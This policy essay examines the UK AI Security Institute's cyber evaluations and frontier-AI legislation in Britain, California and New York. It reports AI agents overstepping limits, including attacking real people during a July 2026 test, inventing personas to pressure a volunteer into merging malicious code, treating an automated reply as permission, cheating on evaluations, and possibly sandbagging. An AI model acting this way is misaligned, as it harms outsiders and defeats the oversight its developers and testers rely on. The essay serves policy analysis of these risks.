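AISI also measures progress with a larger set of shorter tasks. Its researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then calculate the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the researchers estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 they estimated that it was doubling every 4.7 months, which would increase it almost sixfold in a year.

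Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but AISI could not say by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results gave only a minimum estimate of its ability.

AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and the designers did not plant a route through the network for the agent to find. The designers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on its first attempt. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

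The result has several limits, most of them listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and it was smaller and tidier than most real ones. A set-up error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, though Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the agents still had no login details. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same simulation, so the error alone cannot explain the newer models' success.

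AISI was founded to minimise surprise, and this result surprised it. A surprise in a simulation is much better than one in a real attack, but it points to a timing problem. A simulation like Zero Energy takes five months to build, and at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models can complete roughly doubles in that time. The designers have to guess what models will be able to do by the time the simulation is ready, and this time they guessed too low.

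### The test that reached real people

In these simulations AISI tells an agent to attack a network and measures how well it does. In July 2026 some agents also attacked people outside the test.

AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

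Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The figures imply that it acted outside its instructions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. There is less independent evidence than these percentages suggest, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

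AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete their task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the test. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to succeed legitimately.

The institute's precautions were poor. The first of these actions took place on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Its staff then stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had not been watching the runs live. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it was slow to reconsider. It had some warning, since on 21 July it had reported finding models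 cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

The arrangement therefore depended on the unexamined assumption that the agents would restrain themselves. AISI has now rejected that assumption, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This is almost exactly Yudkowsky's advice, but AISI adopted it only after an incident, even though it was as well placed as any government body to follow it earlier.

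AISI responded quickly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported within days that AISI was building tighter network controls and monitoring that could block an agent as it acted. AISI ran the December tests with internet access turned off.

### Ability and intention

AISI also used the July incident to design a new test, a simulation in which an agent could attack software outside the limits of its task. It ran three OpenAI models through the simulation with their filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When the researchers rewrote the instructions to specify what was off limits, GPT-6 Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally.

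GPT-6 Astra was also the only one of the three models that asked for permission. It often asked before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test therefore gives some evidence of how the model treats a limit on its behaviour, which matters more for loss of control than whether the attack worked, the only result a test of ability would have recorded.

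Results about intention, like these, are much harder to interpret than results about ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network can break into networks of that kind, whatever it believed at the time. But a model that suspects it is in a simulation may be more or less likely to break rules than it would be otherwise. AISI named this evaluation awareness as the main limitation of its September results. It was also unsure how far the agents in July had understood that they were dealing with real people.

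A model may fail a test of ability because it is deliberately underperforming. In December 2025 AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting this.

The institute has worked on safety cases, which are closer to the full security mindset. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Writing one forces a developer to say what the system's safety depends on, instead of listing the tests it has passed. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out a cyberattack. That argument was reasonable at the time, when the best models still struggled with most hacking tasks, but it would be very hard to make for GPT-6.2 Astra.

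A developer whose model is capable of serious attacks must instead argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not choose to attack. The evidence on safeguards is mixed. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The experts still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The evidence on whether a model would choose to attack comes mostly from simulations that the model may recognise as simulations.

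Barnett expected officials to adjust when researchers found new ways for models to fail. AISI did so within two months of the July incident, which is some evidence for his view. Habryka doubted that governments would adopt evaluations robust to deception. AISI does not claim to have any, and it calls the problem of spotting failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

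### Who lets the testers in

AISI has no legal right to access the models it tests. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and its lack of a legal right proved important in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI for testing before release, although American organisations had received it. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It appears to be true that AISI did not receive the model before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI's director had confirmed in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne that no body outside the United States had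 Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language report that seems to draw on the Financial Times. A week earlier, the company had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, which is consistent with that statement, but they had no confirmation.

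The suspicion became more plausible later that month, when Trump's administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's explanation, "Because they're American companies". The request does not prove that Washington was behind the earlier decision.

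Another possible motive is that AISI had embarrassed Anthropic in August by publishing what Mythos 5 had done. There is no evidence for this, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, although AISI had also named an OpenAI model. By December AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the White House's request did not cut it off from OpenAI's newer models.

Whichever explanation is right, the decision lay with an American company or the American government. AISI, which Business Standard describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, could not test a model that worried British national security officials. Proposals for a British regulator with statutory powers are partly a response to this weakness, although a British law would be awkward to enforce against a developer whose own government had told it not to comply.

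Voluntary access might also make testers reluctant to publish bad news about the companies they depend on. AISI's reports show little sign of this so far. They name the models that misbehaved and describe AISI's own mistakes in some detail.

Even guaranteed access before release could come too late, because a developer's staff may use a model inside the company for weeks or months before the public can. AISI concluded from its July incident that capable agents can cause harm in that kind of setting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month came from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. To prevent such incidents, a government would need to know about models while companies were still training and testing them.

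### What ministers got for the money

AISI's defenders can reply that it is unfair to judge an advisory body by powers it does not have. AISI exists to tell ministers what is happening, and ministers say it has given them evidence that no other body had. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in December 2025 that AISI was building the scientific ability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

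Developers trust AISI to run their models with some of the filters off, access that few other outsiders have. AISI can also use secret information from the intelligence and defence agencies that is unavailable to academic laboratories.

But other people could see the general trend. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, has published results that imply this length doubles about every 4.2 months, close to AISI's figure for hacking. After sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on the Mythos models in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

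A minister who read all of this would still have had to decide whom to believe, because companies may exaggerate the power of their products and campaigners may exaggerate the danger. Ministers find it harder to dismiss their own scientists. This may be AISI's greatest political value, and it would explain why its directors' letter made such an impression on Burnham in November.

After the December result, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to deal with security weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they could not monitor or repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he admitted the advice was not new, only more urgent. He also cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

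Advice like Haigh's helps against any attacker, human or AI, and British organisations can follow it without permission from the US government or a developer. It does not change the models themselves. When AISI finds that a model attacks people it was not told to attack, it can warn the developer, the minister and the public, but it cannot block the model's release.

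## Britain's promised AI law

Britain set up the world's first AI safety institute, and the Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the companies that make the most powerful models. By the end of November 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Britain is a useful test of whether a government that accepts the danger will also regulate developers.

### From Bletchley to the manifesto

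In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace had surprised even them. That November he hosted the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, the European Union and about two dozen others joined Britain in signing a declaration on AI safety.

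Sunak did not call for legislation, as GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* points out. He relied on voluntary commitments, including a promise by nine companies to let governments test their models before release. But in May 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The same month, 25 leading AI scientists said in the journal Science that governments had done too little since Bletchley. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), they wanted risk assessments with enforceable consequences, and safety cases from developers.

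Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie quotes it in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The promise's narrow scope should have made it easier to keep, because the law would apply to almost no British businesses.

### Why no bill appeared

Labour took office in July 2024 and planned to announce an AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government intends to pass in the coming session. It removed the bill at the last minute without explanation. One technology executive suspected that ministers did not want to spoil their message about economic growth. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that AI was a lower priority and that limits on how many bills each department could introduce might also have contributed.

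In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. One of the bill's main aims was to make AI companies' promise to submit their models for testing legally binding. But *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) describes how the plan slipped. Anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation was the reason for the delay.

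By September 2025 the government had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Yet Kyle had warned that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic".

In public, ministers gave a different explanation. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in November 2025 that AI was "already regulated in the UK", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. This is true of many uses of AI. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan, for example, must obey the laws on lending and discrimination. But these laws mostly apply when somebody uses a system, and they make the user responsible. They give no regulator the power to test a frontier model before its release or block it, a problem that the law promised in the manifesto was supposed to help solve.

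Ministers gave these reasons without denying the danger. They said they took superintelligence seriously and then gave other things priority. This shows that a government can be worried for years without doing much about it, which fits poorly with Barnett's expectation that concern would turn into rules. It does not refute him, because he gave governments until 2035.

### A power to switch AI off

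In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment would have let a minister, as a last resort, order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could also have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

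Members of the House of Lords later proposed similar powers, which a minister could use when an AI system or data centre posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government rejected the idea. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere.

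The Cabinet Office was right that such a power would not be enough, but that is a weak reason to do without it. AISI could stop its own agents quickly in July because it controlled the tests. A minister would need the legal power in a worse case, where the operator of a British data centre refused to act.

A better objection is that nobody can use a kill switch until somebody notices the problem, which took AISI three days. The switch would also come too late if the system had already copied itself to machines abroad. A false alarm could disrupt hospitals and banks, because the data centre being shut down may also run services they depend on. A kill switch makes sense as a rarely used second line of defence, and the last-resort wording suggests that its supporters saw it the same way.

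### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a much more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in Britain. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. A system qualifies if it could seriously harm British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

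Taken alone, this definition would be hard to apply in time. Nobody can test whether a system could defeat the army until the system exists, and a deceptive system might hide the ability. The draft therefore also covers three sorts of "precursor":

- **Resources**, beginning with the computing power used for AI. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, why.
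- **Skills**, beginning with hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions, set by a minister, to avoid significant improvements in these skills.
- **Accelerants**, beginning with automated AI research. Deliberately pursuing this would be a crime in itself.

An individual who developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

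In some ways this is the closest any British proposal has come to the security mindset. The rules on computing power and automated research do not depend on test results, so a model cannot satisfy them by behaving well in a test. Before setting precautions for developers, the minister would also have to publish the threats they address, how each precaution is supposed to work, and the reasons for thinking they are adequate together. Yudkowsky asks for this sort of explanation, though here the minister would have to supply it instead of the developer.

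The rule on skills is weaker because it relies on experts to judge from the available evidence whether a model has improved. A model that deliberately underperformed could mislead them.

There may also be a gap in the rule on automated research, of the kind Schneier's exercise is designed to find. The draft applies only to AI systems that act with "material autonomy". A system does not count as autonomous if a person specified or approved its objectives and methods before each main stage of the research. A company might therefore avoid the rule by employing somebody to approve whatever the system proposed. The draft's rule on skills closes this gap by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The rule on research has no such wording, although a court might still reject an obvious sham.

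Opponents of regulation would instead complain that the draft covers too much. If a company's work significantly improves a model's hacking skill, the draft presumes a substantial risk that the work could help to develop superintelligence. The company would then depend on a court finding that it had been careful enough. General improvements in a model usually make it better at hacking too, so a cautious company would probably stop training more capable models in Britain. ControlAI might well welcome this result. But the same rule could discourage work on models that find security flaws for people to fix, and those models would be useful against the cyberattacks that worry ministers.

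The government refused to back the bill. On the day it was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel had accepted that the bill might not produce an international agreement, but thought it would force the government to confront the problem. He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

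The Commons set the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support and are often never debated. An article on Mondaq predicted that this one would go little further. Seventeen days after the scheduled debate, Burnham's office announced his plans for AI without mentioning the bill, which suggests that it had made little progress.

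### AISI's letter and Burnham's plan

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote a four-page letter to Burnham, and his office published it the next day. Burnham read its main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. The directors believed that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". Their concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times reported that they thought this had come much closer in recent months because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models.

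The sentence Burnham read out is cautious. It gives no date or probability, and "could" commits the directors to very little. Their warning about the lack of reliable evidence for current safety techniques is firmer because it describes what is known now, and someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is decades away can still accept it.

What a regulator could do about that warning depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to satisfy the regulator before training a much more capable model, it could refuse permission for lack of evidence. It could do nothing if it had to prove the danger itself. British law currently gives no regulator the task of approving such training or of proving that it is dangerous.

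Burnham responded with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in its account of the hearing:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

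Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI based on these guardrails. The summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, four years after Bletchley, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

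Hardly any of this binds a developer. The guardrails are Britain's opening position in a negotiation, and G20 agreements are normally political statements that no court can enforce. The Cabinet committee may help ministers act together, but it gives them no new powers over companies. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they are free to refuse.

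The money is more substantial. The Budget provided £500 million, on top of an earlier £200 million. It has to pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier models, so the total is clearer evidence of concern about AI-assisted attacks than about loss of control.

The only law Burnham promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen security rules for essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules are sensible, but they mainly apply to potential victims. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that built the agent would have no matching duty.

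Labour had promised an AI law more than two years before the letter, and officials had already done some of the work on a bill, though it would be harsh to expect a finished law the day after the letter. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Smout and Piper in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, but he did not say when he would replace it.

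### What two committees wanted

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in autumn 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for stricter duties for riskier systems, a ban on some uses and a single AI regulator with the power to impose sanctions. The committee was concerned mostly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. But it also cited OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Sobel chairs this committee, so his amendment, his bill and the committee's report are not three independent signs of what Parliament thinks.

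The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with frontier developers in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether it has met it. Former employees described commercial pressures and restrictive contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

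SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarised the ten weaknesses the committee found. The table compares them with what Burnham's office announced on 30 November.

| Weakness the committee found | What Burnham's office announced |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Possibly AISI's proposed standards |
| No legal power to get access to models | Voluntary evaluation by AISI |
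| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | A guardrail, not yet a duty |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Nothing specific |
| No compulsory safety assessment before the release of high-risk systems | Voluntary evaluation by AISI |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | A guardrail, not yet a duty |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and release | A guardrail that people can "step in", but no new power |
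| Too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall | Nothing specific |
| Inadequate liability and compensation | Nothing specific |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing specific |

To fill these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a model's release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Keeping AISI separate might also help it keep developers' trust, since its testers would not issue the penalties.

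The power over training and testing is probably the most important, since the July attacks by AISI's and OpenAI's agents both happened during tests. The committee also wants developers to give evidence for their safety claims and to be reassessed whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or uses change significantly, which would move much of the burden of proof onto the companies.

The outcome then depends on what the regulator accepts as proof. If it accepts good test results, the problem of evaluation awareness remains. If it demands the reliable evidence that AISI's directors say is missing, it would have to refuse permission for now. Under the committee's plan, ministers would set the acceptable level of risk, which would be much harder than creating the regulator.

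### The case for waiting

The first possible justification for the government's caution is economic growth. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Microsoft has a commercial interest in AI adoption, and a law that made a few companies submit their models for testing would not delay AI across the economy by five years. The business committee calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that safeguards would give small firms the confidence to use it. That argument is plausible, but neither figure estimates the economic costs or benefits of the promised law.

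Alignment with Washington was a stronger reason not to pass a law in 2025 than it is now. Britain depends on American companies for access to frontier models, and a law that annoyed the White House might have put that access at risk. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI even though Britain had no such law. A law might still have led Washington to restrict access sooner.

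Britain's main leverage is its market. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, says Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Developers might leave instead, and British firms would lose the best models. The condition would be far more persuasive if many countries imposed it together, which is a good argument for Burnham's G20 plan. The committee accepts the need for an agreement but says that pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home.

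The best argument for waiting is that early rules can be bad. If Parliament had passed a law in 2024 that listed particular tests, many of those tests would be out of date by now. This is much less of a problem for laws that create powers. A right to examine models, a duty to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers would be as useful for GPT-6 Astra as they would have been for the models of 2024. Most of the gaps the committee found are missing provisions of this kind, and the legal duty to submit models for testing that Kyle's bill would have created was also of this kind.

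A YouGov poll reported by City AM is decent evidence that an AI law would not be unpopular. Nearly four in five people supported a new AI regulator, 96% wanted audits of powerful systems, 90% wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models, and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. City AM did not name the poll's sponsor or give the question wording. Both matter, because campaign groups commission polls on AI, and few people will say they oppose a power to shut down something "unsafe". The poll also did not show how much people cared about AI compared with hospitals or prices, so it is poor evidence that voters would reward a government for passing an AI law.

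Even on the committee's timetable, a bill would probably not become law until 2028. The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, but the current session began only in May 2026. According to the article on Mondaq, the King's Speech that would open the next one is unlikely before late 2027. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, told The Star that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

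Ministers could go faster, since they can introduce a bill that was not in the King's Speech. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week, but the pandemic had already reached Britain.

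## Binding rules in California, the European Union and China

Other governments passed laws while Britain was still promising one. Since August 2023, companies have needed an official security assessment before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. The European Union has regulated the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. Useful questions about each law are what a company must do, who checks that it complies, and whether these requirements and checks would catch a model that deceives its testers.

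### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt was much tougher than the law it has now. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

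Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Data centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut them off. This resembles the kill switch that the British government rejected two years later. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year.

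The bill's most important rule would have forbidden a developer to release or use a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. Passing a test would not have settled whether the risk was unreasonable. A court would have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk and how its precautions compared with those of other companies, but the bill made neither conclusive. A company that relied on a test its model could recognise might therefore have lost in court if its rivals were using something better. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement assessing the risk that the company's protocol was not good enough. This requirement is close to the security mindset because it would have made a company write down how its precautions might fail.

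The bill's ban did not cover training or "reasonable evaluation", so it might not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which came from an evaluation. The developer would still have owed a general duty of care, and a court could have considered whether the evaluation was reasonable.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) gave three main objections to the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It also did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting, and it was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked him and said the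 bill would have stifled innovation.

The objection about small models is an odd reason for a veto, because if small models are dangerous, the state should add rules for them rather than drop the rules for large ones. That objection is also hard to reconcile with the law Newsom signed a year later, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The objection about risky settings suits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones. A biased hiring tool does damage only where employers use it, but an agent that breaks out of a test can do damage before anyone deploys it.

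The lack of evidence was a better reason. Nobody could show in 2024 that a model was about to cause critical harm, and the bill had drawbacks. For example, it would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm even from copies of their models that other people had modified. That would have been very difficult for developers of open-weight models, so the bill might have discouraged such models, which many researchers depend on.

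### What California passed a year later

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned those recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the bill a weaker sequel.

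SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
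- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is fairly broad, since its threshold of fifty casualties is far below the scale of the disasters that worry AISI's directors. It also explicitly covers loss of control, which few laws do. The law is weak in what it requires companies to do about the risk.

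Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law sets no minimum standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required companies to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. For instance, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could apparently write that it seldom uses them.

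Companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a secure portal for these summaries. The rule on internal use is one of the best parts of the law because the July incidents at AISI and OpenAI both happened before or apart from any public release.

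It is now illegal for a company to break its own framework, which was not the case when these commitments were voluntary. But this also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a company that promises nothing specific can't break its promise. A company can also change a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to publish a framework. For the most serious violations, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

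Nobody routinely checks whether companies comply with SB 53. The Assembly committee recorded in a later analysis that the legislature had dropped independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, in response to opposition. The legislature had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. But SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

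### The clause on deceptive models

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased and must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

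The exception for tests designed to provoke deception makes sense. Researchers run such tests all the time, and having to report every success would create a great deal of paperwork for the state and perhaps discourage the research. The exception is also fairly narrow, since a developer might still have to report a model that deceived it during a test of hacking skill.

The larger problem is that a developer can only report the deception it discovers. California will start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents in 2027. If a summary lists no deception, the models may have been honest, or they may have deceived their developers without being caught, so the summary would not be strong evidence of honesty.

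The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or bodily injury. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the requirement of death or injury was a late amendment. These definitions leave a surprising gap. In July, one of AISI's agents tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Nobody was injured, and the agent deceived an outsider, not the people running the test. If a developer's agent did the same, the developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

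SB 53 deals only briefly with detecting deception. It requires a company's framework to describe how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. A careful company might examine the model's internal workings, monitor it constantly and measure how often its detectors catch models that researchers have made deceptive. Another might write only that it tests its models for bad behaviour before using them. Both answers count as frameworks under the law, as Habryka feared.

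### New York and Illinois

New York followed almost the same path as California. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

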